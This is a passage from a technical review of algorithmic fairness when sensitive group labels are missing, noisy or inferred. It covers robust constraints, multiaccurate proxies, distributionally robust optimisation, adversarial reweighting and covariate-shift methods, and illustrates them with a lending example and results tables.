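| Coverage, 16 regions | Chain or not | 4.5 | 4.1 | 2.6 |
| Coverage, race (Adult) | Sex | 3.7 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| Coverage, sex (Adult) | Race | 2.8 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Equal opportunity, race (Adult) | Sex | 8.7 | 8.5 | 4.7 |
| Equal opportunity, sex (Adult) | Race | 6.0 | 5.6 | 0.4 |

Adjusting by sex reduced the coverage error across races almost as much as adjusting by race did, which surprised Gupta and colleagues. This may be because a model that makes too few positive predictions overall will usually make too few in most groups, so raising the rate helps under almost any grouping. A comparison with a single adjustment applied to everyone would have tested this explanation, but the experiments did not include one. The same proxies barely helped with equal opportunity.

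Small groups were a problem here too. With 24 languages and 35 countries, some of them rare in the data, adjustment reduced or eliminated the errors on the training data but increased them on held-out data, even when it used the true groups.

### Constraints that allow for wrong labels

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020) bound how far a fairness constraint can be violated when some group labels are wrong, in *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups*. If the constraint holds for the people labelled as group j, its violation for the true group j is at most the total variation distance between the two groups' distributions, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. If the labels get the group's size right, this distance is at most the share of its members who are mislabelled. If that share is 10%, then a constraint that holds exactly for the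 labelled group can be violated by up to 0.1 for the true group.

Their first method requires the constraint to hold for every possible true group within a distance γⱼ of the labelled one:

minimise f(θ) subject to max { E[h(θ, X, Y)] over p̃ⱼ : TV(p̃ⱼ, p̂ⱼ) ≤ γⱼ } ≤ 0, for every group j

Here f is the training loss and TV is the total variation distance. The distribution of people labelled as group j is p̂ⱼ, and p̃ⱼ is a candidate for the distribution of the true group. The expectation is over p̃ⱼ. The function h measures the violation, such as how far the group's approval rate falls below the lowest permitted rate.

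This can be far too strict. Suppose each group's approval rate may be at most 0.05 below the overall rate, and γ is 0.1 for every group. A group's true rate could be 0.1 below its measured rate, so every measured rate would have to be at least 0.05 above the overall rate. That is impossible, because the overall rate is an average of the groups' rates. The only exceptions are models that approve everyone or at most 5% of applicants.

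The second method uses more detail about the errors. From a small sample with both labels and true groups, the developer estimates how likely people with each label are to belong to each true group. What remains unknown is how true membership relates to decisions and outcomes, which is the same uncertainty that Kallus and colleagues describe. The practical version of the algorithm repeats these steps:

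1. For the current model, find the worst case. This is the set of membership probabilities, one for each combination of decision, outcome, label and true group, that fits the estimates and violates the constraints most. A linear program finds it.
2. Adjust the model's parameters by one gradient step to reduce the loss and the violations in that worst case.
3. Update the Lagrange multipliers as in ordinary constrained training.

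A more expensive version provably converges to a nearly optimal solution, but this one has no such guarantee.

In a test on the Adult dataset, Wang and colleagues assigned a random share of people to the wrong racial group. The constraint allowed each group's true positive rate to be at most 0.05 below the overall rate. A negative violation means that the true groups met the constraint. On held-out data, a model trained without the constraint had an error of 14.5% and a violation of 0.023, compared with 14.6% and −0.047 for a model trained with the true groups. The table shows the robust methods' averages over ten random splits.

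| Share of labels wrong | Error, first method | Violation, first method | Error, second method | Violation, second method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15.2% | 0.002 | 14.8% | −0.048 |
| 20% | 20.0% | −0.045 | 15.7% | −0.048 |
| 30% | 21.6% | −0.044 | 15.8% | 0.002 |
| 40% | 20.9% | −0.019 | 18.8% | −0.016 |
| 50% | 21.9% | −0.030 | 21.8% | 0.004 |

The few positive violations are within one standard error of zero. Training as if every group label were right kept the error low, but the violation for the true groups grew with the share of wrong labels. Robustness added little error when few labels were wrong and the developer knew the pattern of wrong labels. When 50% of the labels were wrong, both robust models were only slightly more accurate than predicting that nobody earns over $50,000, which has an error of about 24%.

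The results were similar for equalised odds on Taiwanese credit card data, with education as the sensitive attribute. The second method's error was 18.0% with the true groups, 18.2% with 10% of group labels wrong, and 21.1% with 50% wrong.

All these labelling errors were random, whereas errors in inferring groups from surnames and addresses are often related to income. The theory allows for such errors if the developer has a valid limit on them, but the experiments do not test the methods on them.

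### A proxy that many developers can use

Sometimes another organisation holds the group records that a lender lacks. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021), in *Multiaccurate Proxies for Downstream Fairness*, suggest that this organisation train a proxy for group membership and share the proxy instead of the records. Developers would then use the proxy in their fairness constraints without seeing anyone's recorded group.

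The main version of the method concerns equal error rates. Let z be 1 for members of a group and 0 for others, and let ẑ(x) be the proxy's value for someone with features x. The proxy is good enough if, for every model h that a developer might choose,

| E[z · 1(h(x) ≠ y)] / E[z] − E[ẑ(x) · 1(h(x) ≠ y)] / E[ẑ(x)] | ≤ α

The first fraction is the group's true error rate, and the second is the rate the developer would calculate from the proxy. If each group's calculated rate is within α of its true rate, then groups with equal calculated rates have true rates that differ by at most 2α.

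This is a form of multiaccuracy, which requires predictions to be right on average within every set in a large collection. Multicalibration also requires them to be right on average at each level of prediction. A multiaccurate proxy need not identify individuals well. In the example with two neighbourhoods, it could give everyone in the high-income neighbourhood a value of 0.7 for group A. Although no individual's true value is 0.7, the proxy gives the correct approval rates for any model that uses only the neighbourhood.

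For demographic parity, each relevant set contains the people a possible model would approve. These sets do not depend on outcomes, so one proxy can serve every prediction task. For equal error rates, each set contains the people a model would misclassify, which depends on their actual outcomes. The organisation therefore needs outcomes from a sample of the developers' tasks, or has to assume that the outcomes follow a rule from a known family.

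Training is another game between two players:

1. The learner chooses a proxy that predicts membership with a low squared error, plus the current penalties.
2. The auditor searches for the model and task for which the proxy misstates the group's errors most, and penalises that discrepancy.
3. After many rounds, the final proxy is the average of the learner's choices.

Diana and colleagues prove that, with high probability, this produces a proxy within any chosen α for the tasks in the training data. The theorem assumes that the families of models and proxies have limited complexity, that each player can solve its optimisation problem, and that some mixture of the available proxies meets the condition exactly. In practice, the auditor's search has to use a heuristic.

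An exact proxy may not exist for equal error rates. The true probability of membership given x is always exact for demographic parity, but for equal error rates it is guaranteed to be exact only if group and outcome are unrelated among people with the same x. The organisation can check for a discrepancy because its data contain groups and outcomes for the same people, but a developer who receives only the proxy cannot.

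*Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* (2025) studies a related problem, in which a developer receives proxies with known error rates and has to judge whether a model is multiaccurate or multicalibrated for the true groups. These groups can overlap, as with white women over 40.

### Inferring groups from clusters

Most of these methods need group records for somebody, if only in a census. Lin and Booth (2026), in *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, try to do without them. Generalised linear models include linear and logistic regression, and "high-dimensional" means that there may be more features than people. Lin and Booth assume that some of the features form clusters, one for each sensitive group. Their method has three stages:

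1. Estimate the clusters by alternating between two calculations, each person's probability of belonging to each cluster and the typical features of each cluster.
2. Predict every feature from these probabilities by linear regression, and keep only the residuals, the part of each feature that the clusters do not explain.
3. Fit the model to the residuals, with a limit or penalty on the association between its predictions and the estimated groups. If there are many features, a variable-selection procedure picks a small number of them.

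The first stage works better when the clusters are farther apart. Suppose two groups of equal size differ in one normally distributed feature. Assigning each person to the group with the nearer average is right 84% of the time if the averages are two standard deviations apart, but only 60% of the time if they are half a standard deviation apart.

A larger risk is that the clusters reflect something else, such as age or occupation. Lin and Booth screen the features by estimating the groups from each one separately and comparing the results. For classification, one option is to choose the estimate with the smallest differences between groups. But a meaningless grouping would also tend to show small differences, so this rule could favour a proxy unrelated to race or sex. Lin and Booth report much smaller disparities with a modest loss of accuracy on datasets including Adult and COMPAS. Researchers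 can check this result because those datasets record the sensitive attribute, but a lender without such records could not.

### Is the guess itself an intrusion?

Someone who chose not to state their race or religion may object to a lender inferring it. *Group fairness without demographics using social networks* (2023) describes risks to privacy and dignity, especially for vulnerable groups such as queer or religious communities. It also notes that categories such as race and gender are cultural constructs that change over time. A proxy imposes one set of categories on people who might describe themselves differently.

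A defender of proxies can reply that a model may treat groups differently whether or not anyone infers membership, and that nobody would notice the disparity without an estimate of it. Measuring the disparity also requires only averages, so an auditor can delete each person's membership probabilities afterwards. Chen, Kallus and colleagues describe such an arrangement in US lending, where regulators used inferred race to assess disparities but lenders could not use it to make decisions.

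This reply is weaker for training, where a proxy may pass between organisations and remain in use for years. A multiaccurate proxy could in principle reveal little about individuals, but the training method of Diana and colleagues also rewards accurate individual predictions. They cite alternatives that avoid guessing people's groups. People can state their group to a trusted third party or keep the information themselves, and cryptography lets a developer compute with the answers without seeing them. Differential privacy, which adds random noise, can limit what a trained model reveals about any one person. These approaches still depend on people being willing to answer. A developer can also train a model without any group information.

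A proxy is hardest to defend when it is used to make individual decisions. If a lender sets a separate threshold for each inferred racial group, an applicant can be denied a loan because of a wrong guess about their race, and may never learn of the guess or be able to correct it.

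## Can a model be made fair with no group information at all?

Without recorded groups or a proxy for them, a lender cannot impose any of the three fairness criteria, but it can still try to protect the people its model serves worst. *A Survey on Fairness Without Demographics* (Kenfack, Kahou and Aïvodji, 2024) describes this as the usual aim of methods for cases where sensitive attributes are completely missing.

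Researchers call this aim max-min fairness and trace it to the philosopher John Rawls, who held that a just arrangement makes the worst-off group as well off as possible. It permits inequality, and *M²FGB* (2025) contrasts it with methods that reduce gaps between groups, which can succeed by harming one group without helping another.

The two goals can lead to different models. In the two-band lender's target market, approving only the high band gives an error rate of 30% for group A and 36% for group B. Approving everyone equalises the true positive rates but raises the error rates to 40% and 52%. Max-min fairness on error rates therefore favours approving only the high band, even if everyone's group is known, and this leaves the gap of 0.333 in true positive rates.

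### Covering every group above a certain size

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, use distributionally robust optimisation (DRO). Instead of minimising the average loss on the source distribution P, they minimise the worst average loss over all distributions Q that are close to P:

minimise over θ the maximum of E_Q[ℓ(θ)], over all Q with χ²(Q, P) ≤ r

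Here ℓ(θ) is the model's loss on one person. If w is the density of Q divided by the density of P, the chi-square divergence χ²(Q, P) is the average of (w − 1)² over P. The allowed distributions form a ball of radius r around P.

Suppose an unknown group makes up a share α of the source, where α is at most one half. Its members' distribution is one possible Q. Any kind of person is at most 1/α times as common in the group as in the source, so w lies between 0 and 1/α. This means w − 1 is at most 1/α − 1 in absolute value, and the divergence is at most (1/α − 1)². A ball with that radius, which is 16 for α = 0.2, therefore contains the distribution of every group whose share is between α and one half. The largest average loss over distributions in the ball is an upper limit on each such group's average loss, so the developer needs to know only a minimum group size.

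The radius is larger than necessary. Since w averages 1 and never exceeds 1/α, the average of w² is at most 1/α, so a radius of 1/α − 1 would be enough, which is 4 for α = 0.2. A radius of 16 covers groups as small as 1/17 of the population (5.9%), so it guards against more distributions than the developer asked for.

Searching over all the distributions directly would be expensive, but the problem has a simpler dual form. For any threshold η,

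worst average loss ≤ η + C · √(source average of (ℓ − η)₊²), with C = √(1 + r)

where (ℓ − η)₊ is the amount by which a loss exceeds η, or zero if it does not. The inequality follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, because the average of w² is at most 1 + r. At the best η, the two sides are equal. (Hashimoto and colleagues print 2r instead of r under the root, which fits a divergence defined with a factor of one half. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, give the constant in the form used here.)

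Training works as follows:

1. Choose a threshold η.
2. Fit the model that minimises the average of (ℓ − η)₊², using ordinary gradient descent.
3. Calculate the right-hand side of the inequality, adjust η and repeat. For convex losses, a binary search finds the best value.

People with losses below η have no influence on the fit, and everyone else's influence is proportional to how far their loss exceeds η. With η = 0.5, someone with a loss of 1.5 has five times the influence of someone with a loss of 0.7.

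For example, suppose 90% of people are at −1 on a line and 10% are at +1. The model is a single point on the line, and each person's loss is their distance from it. Ordinary training places the point at −1, which gives the majority no loss and the minority a loss of 2. DRO places it near 0, which gives both groups a loss of about 1.

### When badly served users leave

Hashimoto and colleagues designed the method for services that retrain on their own users' data. In their model, the expected number of users from group k in the next round is

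(current users) × ν(average loss of group k) + (new arrivals)

where ν is the share who stay, which falls as the loss rises. A badly served group shrinks, has less influence on the next model and is then served even worse. This can happen even if the groups start out equal in size and accuracy, because chance differences grow. In a simulation where users left at a rate equal to their group's error rate, ordinary training became unstable, and in most runs one group's accuracy fell rapidly after about 300 rounds. With DRO, it stayed at about 80%.

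They also prove that if the worst-case loss stays below a certain limit in every round, no group's share falls below α, so the protection continues. This condition is hard to check in practice because the limit depends on how users respond to errors and how many new users arrive.

To test the idea with people, they trained autocomplete systems on 366,361 tweets in African-American English and Standard American English. For each of five mixes of the two dialects, they trained one system with DRO and one without. On the online task marketplace Mechanical Turk, 1,000 people each used one of these systems to retype ten tweets in one dialect. Participants rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would keep using the system.

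Hashimoto and colleagues then simulated many rounds of use from these answers. For the minority dialect, DRO raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and retention from 0.7 to 0.85, with slight falls for the majority dialect. Participants' comments suggested that they valued help with slang more than with common words. But the retention figures are based on what participants said they would do, and participants were assigned a dialect, so they may not have spoken it themselves.

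### Which new populations does the ball cover?

The limit on the worst group's loss also applies to the average loss on a target population that is a new mixture of the source's subpopulations, provided that each subpopulation had a share of at least α in the source. The target's average loss is a weighted average of the subpopulations' losses, so it cannot exceed the largest of them.

The ball also contains other changes, such as a moderate covariate shift. In the two-band example with groups of equal size, the target's divergence from the source is 0.18, well within the radius of 1 that corresponds to α = 0.5. DRO would therefore limit the lender's average loss in the new market, but not the gap in true positive rates.

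Like importance weighting, this method doesn't protect against inputs that never occur in the source, because every Q in the ball is a reweighting of P. The target can also fall outside the ball if rare inputs become much more common. For example, if one kind of applicant grows from 1% of the source to half of the target, the divergence is about 24, which exceeds the radius of 16.

Methods that prepare only for new mixtures of subpopulations can also fail when the people within a subpopulation change. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) evaluates one leading method, PDE, on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs. PDE's worst-group accuracy fell by about 34.7% when the distribution within the minority group shifted.

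### An adversary that looks for regions of error

DRO can put extra weight on any set of people with high loss, even if all they have in common is a wrong label. In *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020) restrict the weights to patterns that a second model can recognise. They assume that group membership is correlated with the features and labels, as race often is with postcode, so that a badly served group will appear as a region of high loss.

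Their method, ARL, is a game between a learner with parameters θ and an adversary with parameters φ:

minimise over θ, maximise over φ: the sum of λ(x, y) · ℓ(θ; x, y), with λ(x, y) = 1 + f(x, y) / (average of f)

The adversary's output f(x, y) lies between 0 and 1 and should be high where the learner makes large errors. Dividing by the average stops the adversary from raising every weight at once, and adding 1 keeps every example in the training data. The two models train in turn. The adversary shifts weight towards regions of high loss, and the learner reduces its weighted loss. A very flexible adversary could pick out individual outliers. On the small datasets tested, a linear adversary worked best.

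Lahoti and colleagues used the Adult and COMPAS datasets and LSAC, a dataset on law students. They removed race and sex from the data and used them only to measure the results. The table shows the AUC of the worst-served group, averaged over ten runs. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | DRO, original tuning | DRO, tuned for overall AUC | ARL |
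|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.867 | 0.843 | 0.869 | 0.881 |
| LSAC | 0.790 | 0.638 | 0.683 | 0.798 |
| COMPAS | 0.674 | 0.572 | 0.616 | 0.658 |

ARL raised the AUC for the smallest group in Adult from 0.875 to 0.942. The overall AUC also rose by about 0.01 on Adult and LSAC. On COMPAS, ARL did slightly worse than ordinary training for the worst-served group, and DRO did much worse.

Lahoti and colleagues suspect two causes on COMPAS, noisy labels and groups that are hard to identify. A linear model could predict race from the features and label with 90% accuracy on Adult and 94% on LSAC, but only 61% on COMPAS. (Accuracy exaggerates how identifiable a group is when most people belong to one race.)

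Some of the gain on Adult may come from balancing the labels instead of protecting groups. Only 23% of people have a positive label, and the adversary gave high weights to all of them, including those whom the learner already classified correctly. Simple weights based on the known groups also suggest that balancing the labels helps. The smallest group had an AUC of 0.883 when people were weighted by the rarity of their group, and 0.932 when they were weighted by the rarity of their group and label together.

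### Learning the groups along with the models

Cai, Khalili and Zhang (2025), in *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm*, replace the protected groups with groups that the algorithm learns. A group classifier sends each person to one of K groups, and each group has its own prediction model. Let R_k(h) be the error rate of model h in group k, h_k the group's own model, and h₀ a single model trained on everyone. The method asks for two properties:

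- Rationality: R_k(h_k) ≤ R_k(h₀), so no group would do better with the single model.
- Envy-freeness: R_k(h_k) ≤ R_k(h_j) for every j, so no group would do better with another group's model.

The objective, which training maximises, adds up the margins by which these properties hold:

average over k of [R_k(h₀) − R_k(h_k) + average over j of (R_k(h_j) − R_k(h_k))]

In practice, the algorithm uses a smooth approximation and updates the group classifier and the models together by gradient steps. It also penalises unequal group sizes, because the group classifier tended to assign most people to one group without this penalty.

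Cai and colleagues compare the best value of this objective for the learned groups with the best value for the true ones. Under their assumptions, the learned groups fall short by at most

3 × the largest discrepancy between a learned group and the corresponding true group

The discrepancy measures how much the rate of disagreement between two models can differ between the two groups. If some pair of models disagrees on 20% of people in a learned group and 30% in the true one, the discrepancy is at least 0.1 and the permitted shortfall is at least 0.3, which is large when error rates differ by only a few percentage points. The theorem also evaluates each set of groups on its own members, so it does not limit the harm to a true group whose members the algorithm has scattered across several learned ones.

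The table shows accuracy on held-out source data with two groups. The recorded attribute is race in Adult and in the COMPAS task of predicting violent reoffending, sex in German credit records, and age in a bank's marketing data.

| Dataset | One model for everyone | A model for each recorded group | A model for each learned group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 81.3% | 80.7% | 83.4% |
| COMPAS, violent reoffending | 81.4% | 79.9% | 81.9% |
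| German credit | 70.7% | 65.9% | 74.2% |
| Bank marketing | 88.9% | 88.8% | 90.2% |

Splitting by the recorded attribute lowered accuracy each time, probably in part because each model had less data. The learned split did better, but it used a neural network to choose between two logistic regressions, while the model in the first column was a single logistic regression. That extra flexibility could explain some of the improvement.

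The main fairness measure is the share of people for whom the assigned model does at least as well as the others. On Adult, it was 90.7% with learned groups and 91.6% with groups based on race. On the German data, it was 90.6% with learned groups and 78.9% with groups based on sex. These scores describe the groups each method uses, so they do not show whether the learned split served women or non-white people better. Cai and colleagues did not compare their method with DRO or ARL.

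### Chasing outliers and wrong labels

Hashimoto and colleagues warned that a few bad data points can look just like a badly served minority. Zhai and colleagues found this problem in the COMPAS dataset. Over five rounds, they removed the 1,000 highest-loss examples from the 5,049 in the training set. On the original data, DRO had been unstable and less accurate than ordinary training, but it became stable and accurate on the remaining examples. They then flipped 20% of the labels, which made DRO perform much worse and ordinary training only slightly worse.

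ARL is also vulnerable to wrong labels. When Lahoti and colleagues tested ARL and DRO on the Adult dataset, both got worse as the share of wrong labels rose. DRO, set to protect groups making up at least 20% of the data, performed about as well as ARL until more than 20% of the labels were wrong, and then did much worse.

Zhai and colleagues' remedy, DORO, discards the small share of examples with the highest losses in each training batch and applies DRO to the rest. The table shows accuracy for the worst-served group on COMPAS, CelebA and CivilComments, a dataset for recognising toxic online comments.

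| Dataset | Ordinary training | Chi-square DRO | Chi-square DORO |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8% | 67.3% | 69.2% |
| CelebA | 53.9% | 67.8% | 68.3% |
| CivilComments | 64.6% | 65.6% | 67.2% |

DRO's benefit was large only on CelebA, where it also cut average accuracy from 95.0% to 83.9%. DORO improved on DRO in every case, though sometimes by less than the uncertainty in the results.

A high loss does not prove that a point is an outlier, as *Contextures* (2025) acknowledges in a later account of the same problem. In some of the CelebA runs, DORO discarded 1% of each batch, while the smallest group made up about 0.8% of the data, so the filter could in principle have removed the people the method was meant to protect. *Towards Harmless Rawlsian Fairness Regardless of Demographic Prior* (2024) takes a gentler approach by making losses more even across people and capping the influence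 of the largest ones. It concludes that equalising accuracy in classification may still require group information.

Zhai and colleagues also used group labels in these experiments to choose the settings and the stopping point, based on worst-group accuracy on validation data. They tried several selection rules that did not need group labels, but none was satisfactory.

### Is the worst-served region a protected group?

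The worst distribution in the ball may not correspond to any social group. If the loss is 1 for each mistake and 0 otherwise, a ball of radius 16 includes a distribution made up entirely of the model's mistakes whenever its error rate is at least 5.9%. The worst-case loss is then 1 whether the error rate is 6% or 40%, so it cannot be used to choose between two such models. Smooth losses reduce this problem, but the worst distribution can still put its weight on misclassified people from every group.

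Hashimoto and colleagues therefore call their method unsuitable for high-stakes decisions such as loans, criminal justice and admissions, where the groups that need protection are known and may differ from those DRO finds. This objection is serious for the lender. The method suits autocomplete better, because the developer may not know in advance which users need protection and can reasonably measure harm by prediction loss.

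A group can also have a high loss because its outcomes are hard to predict. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) examined 400 combinations of a US state, a grouping by sex or race, and a single feature used to predict income. In 73% of them, the two groups differed clearly in how much a better model could reduce their error. In North Dakota, age was about ten times more predictive for non-white workers than for white workers. If nothing in the data can reduce the loss of the group with the highest loss, concentrating on that group may achieve little and make predictions worse for other people.

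Choosing the wrong groups can do harm even when the developer names them explicitly. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) tested GroupDRO, which minimises the worst loss among a given list of groups, on images and text. Some ways of dividing the data made the model fairer than ordinary training did, while others lowered accuracy for the worst-served group and widened the gap between it and the best-served one. By contrast, *Robust Mixture Models for Algorithmic Fairness Under Latent Heterogeneity* (2025) tested a method that infers hidden groups, and it generally performed well on the worst-served group however the researchers defined the groups in testing.

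### Better for the worst-off, but no more equal

The evidence is mixed on whether improving worst-case performance also improves parity. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* cites some experiments in which it did not and others in which it improved equalised odds. This is expected, because when the loss falls for the worst-served group, the gap between groups can shrink, stay the same, or grow if other groups gain more.

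Lahoti and colleagues also trained models with MinDiff, which uses recorded race and sex to narrow the differences between groups. False positive rates for the two sexes then differed by only 0.02 to 0.05. But on Adult, the AUC of the worst-served group was 0.835, below the 0.867 from ordinary training and the 0.881 from ARL. On LSAC, it was 0.805 with MinDiff, slightly above ARL's 0.798.

A developer who wants small gaps between groups may do better with a method that targets those gaps directly. In *Unbiased Model Prediction Without Using Protected Attribute Information* (2026), a method that tries to reduce disparities by using unprotected attributes correlated with the protected ones outperformed ARL on face images. This is close to using a proxy for group membership, and it works only if the chosen attributes are related to the groups that matter.

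### How much are group labels worth?

Recent comparisons give a rough estimate of how much group labels help. *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (2025) lists worst-group accuracy for GroupDRO, which trains with group labels, and for JTT, which gives more weight to examples that a first model misclassified. The datasets contain bird photographs, CelebA faces, online comments and pairs of sentences.

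| Dataset | GroupDRO, groups known in training | JTT, groups known only for tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 91.4% | 86.7% |
| CelebA | 88.9% | 81.1% |
| CivilComments | 70.0% | 69.3% |
| MultiNLI | 77.7% | 72.6% |

Training without group labels cost between 0.7 and 7.8 percentage points, and JTT still needed the labels for tuning.

Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, use no group information in training or tuning. They start from TabPFN, a model pretrained on many synthetic tables, which predicts a new case by comparing it with labelled examples. Their method clusters the examples within each class, treats the clusters as groups and applies GroupDRO. It adjusts only 8,320 parameters, 0.016% of the model, which control how much attention weight the model gives each labelled example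 when predicting a new case.

In a simulation, two minority groups each made up 5% of the training data but a quarter of the test data. For the typical minority case, 23% of the attention went to examples from its own group before the adjustment and 56% afterwards. On five tabular benchmarks, the method's average worst-group accuracy was substantially higher than that of the unadjusted model and the other robust methods tested without the true groups. But Kim and colleagues needed the true groups to measure that gain, so a lender without group records could not run the same check.

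## What works when groups are unrecorded and covariates shift too?

A lender that enters a new market without group records has to handle both the missing records and a shift in applicants, and each problem makes the other harder to solve. Importance weighting works only if the relationship between features and labels stays the same, but leaving out the sensitive attribute can change that relationship. Group proxies work only if the relationship between features and groups stays the same, but a shift in applicants can change it.

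### How a missing attribute changes the label rule

For applicants with the same recorded features x, the repayment rate is an average of the two groups' rates:

P(Y=1 | x) = P(Y=1 | x, A=0) · P(A=0 | x) + P(Y=1 | x, A=1) · P(A=1 | x)

Suppose that, among these applicants, 70% of group 0 and 50% of group 1 repay, in both the source and the target. If group 1 makes up 20% of these applicants in the source, the overall repayment rate is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.66. If it makes up 60% in the target, the rate falls to 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.58. P(Y | X) therefore changes even though P(Y | X, A) stays the same.

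The change equals the shift in group 1's share, 0.4, times the difference between the groups' rates, −0.2. Importance weights cannot correct it because they alter how much applicants with features x count in training, but not the share of them who repay. Even with perfect weights and unlimited source data, the lender would predict 66%.

Alabdulmohsin, Chiou and colleagues (2022) derive this error for any number of unrecorded subgroups in *Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies*. Assuming prior-probability shift instead also generally leaves an error, because the features of people with the same label change too.

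An unrecorded variable can reverse the apparent relationship between a feature and the outcome. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, simulated several populations in which the outcome rose with a feature. An unrecorded variable affected both, and its average differed between populations. In a regression on the pooled data, the outcome fell as the feature rose. Adding another feature that carried information about the unrecorded variable improved predictions in new populations.

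If the unrecorded variable is race, however, this remedy lets the model pick up race from other features. Reddy and colleagues don't recommend it in such cases because the model could exploit sensitive information and make unfair predictions.

### A proxy that no longer fits

The same shift makes a proxy learned on source data inaccurate. The proxy would give each target applicant with features x a 20% chance of belonging to group 1, when the true figure is 60%.

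Suppose the remaining applicants have features z, and group 1 makes up 60% of them in both populations. The target population contains 100 applicants with features x, all of whom the lender approves, and 100 with features z, all of whom it rejects.

| | Group 0 approved | Group 1 approved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True groups | 40 of 80 (50%) | 60 of 120 (50%) | 0 |
| Source proxy | 80 of 120 (67%) | 20 of 80 (25%) | 42 points |

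The proxy shows a large gap where none exists. The lender would have to approve both kinds of applicant at the same rate to close it, thereby discarding all the information the features provide about repayment.

Proxies are imperfect even without a shift. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) proves that predictions can be independent of each person's most likely group and still depend on their true group. A shift adds an error that a developer cannot measure without some group records from the target distribution.

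### Updating the proxy for new group shares

A developer with group records in the source can sometimes update the proxy. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues assume that the group shares change while the features and labels within each group keep their distribution. Their correction needs only unlabelled inputs from the target:

1. On the source, estimate each group's repayment rate at x and its share of the applicants there.
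2. Train a classifier to guess people's groups. Run it on the target, and solve for the group shares that would produce the observed guesses.
3. Multiply each group's share at x by its new overall share divided by its old one, then rescale the results to add up to one.
4. Use these corrected shares to average the groups' repayment rates.

Suppose group 1 makes up 20% of the source overall, and the classifier assigns 80% of group 1 and 10% of group 0 to group 1. If it assigns 52% of the target to group 1, then group 1 makes up (0.52 − 0.1) / (0.8 − 0.1) = 60% of the target. Group 1's overall share has tripled and group 0's has halved, so their shares at x become 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 and 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The predicted repayment rate is then 58%, which is correct.

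The developer can repeat steps 2 to 4 for each new market without retraining the model. But the method is designed for accuracy, and under its assumption a fixed classifier's fairness gaps do not change. It would help with fairness by supplying the corrected shares as a proxy. If the features within a group also shift, the classifier's rates of 80% and 10% no longer apply, and the estimated shares will be wrong.

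### Groups in the source only

In *Fair Transfer Learning with Missing Protected Attributes*, Coston, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2019) address the case where one of the two populations has no group records. They aim for mean score parity, a version of demographic parity that compares groups' average predicted probabilities instead of their approval rates.

Prevalence-constrained covariate shift (PCCS) is for a developer with groups in the source but not in the target. It starts from ordinary importance weights w_CS(x), which depend only on the features, so it assumes that P(Y | X) stays fixed. It then looks for new weights wᵢ that change these as little as possible:

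minimise the sum of |wᵢ − w_CS(xᵢ)| over the people in the source

subject to three conditions:

- The weighted shares of positive labels in any two groups differ by at most δ.
- Each group keeps the share of the total weight that w_CS gives it.
- No weight is negative.

The condition on total weight makes the constraints linear, so a standard solver can find the best weights. Any learning algorithm that accepts weighted examples can then train the model.

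For example, suppose δ is 0.05 and each group has 100 people, all with an initial weight of 1. In group A, 60 people repay, and in group B, 40 do. One optimal solution raises the weights of group A's defaulters and group B's repayers to 1.36 and leaves the other weights at 1. The weighted repayment rates are then 52.5% in group A and 47.5% in group B.

PCCS equalises label rates in the weighted source data, which encourages equal scores in the target but doesn't guarantee them. The two-band lender is a case where it fails. Across both groups, 35% of target applicants are in the high band, compared with 50% in the source, so the importance weights are 0.7 for the high band and 1.3 for the low band. Both groups have the same mix of bands in the source, and both have a weighted repayment rate of 54%. The constraint already holds, so PCCS changes nothing. In the target, a model that predicts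 80% for the high band and 40% for the low band gives average scores of 60% in group A and 48% in group B.

### Groups in the target only

Target-fair covariate shift (TFCS) is for the opposite case. A company might have no group records for its past customers but find a survey of the new market that includes race and sex. Because mean score parity does not involve outcomes, the developer can measure it on the target directly:

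fairness loss = the sum, over every pair of groups, of (difference between their average scores)²

The method minimises

combined loss = source loss weighted by w_CS + λ × fairness loss on the target

where λ sets the importance of fairness. TFCS reduces this loss by adjusting a separate set of training weights w:

1. Set every training weight to 1 or to its importance weight.
2. Fit the model's parameters θ to the source data using the weights w.
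3. Calculate how the combined loss would respond to a small change in θ.
4. Calculate how θ would respond to a small increase in each person's weight. Adjust the weights in the direction that lowers the combined loss.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

The calculation in step 4 uses the formula

change in θ per unit of wᵢ = −H⁻¹ ∇Lᵢ

where ∇Lᵢ is the gradient of person i's loss and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the total weighted loss. At the fitted parameters, the weighted gradients of all the individual losses add up to zero. Extra weight on one person makes the sum non-zero, and the formula gives the move in θ that brings it back to zero.

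TFCS therefore needs a loss that is twice differentiable. The combined loss is generally not convex in the weights, so different starting weights can lead to different models. A developer could also minimise the combined loss over θ directly. Optimising the weights instead limits the search to models that some weighting of the source data would produce.

If the two-band lender knows the target groups, it can at least measure the gap of 12 points in average scores. But the gap is always 0.3 times the difference between the high-band and low-band scores, so the lender can shrink it only by making the scores less informative. Richer features would give the lender more options.

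For developers with groups in both populations, Coston and colleagues suggest running PCCS first and using its weights as the starting point for TFCS.

### Health costs and mobile loans

Coston and colleagues tested both methods with logistic regression. The first task used MEPS data from 2015 to predict whether a person's annual health costs would exceed the median of $1,272. The source data covered people earning less than $21,000, and the target data covered everyone else. The groups were Black and white women and men.

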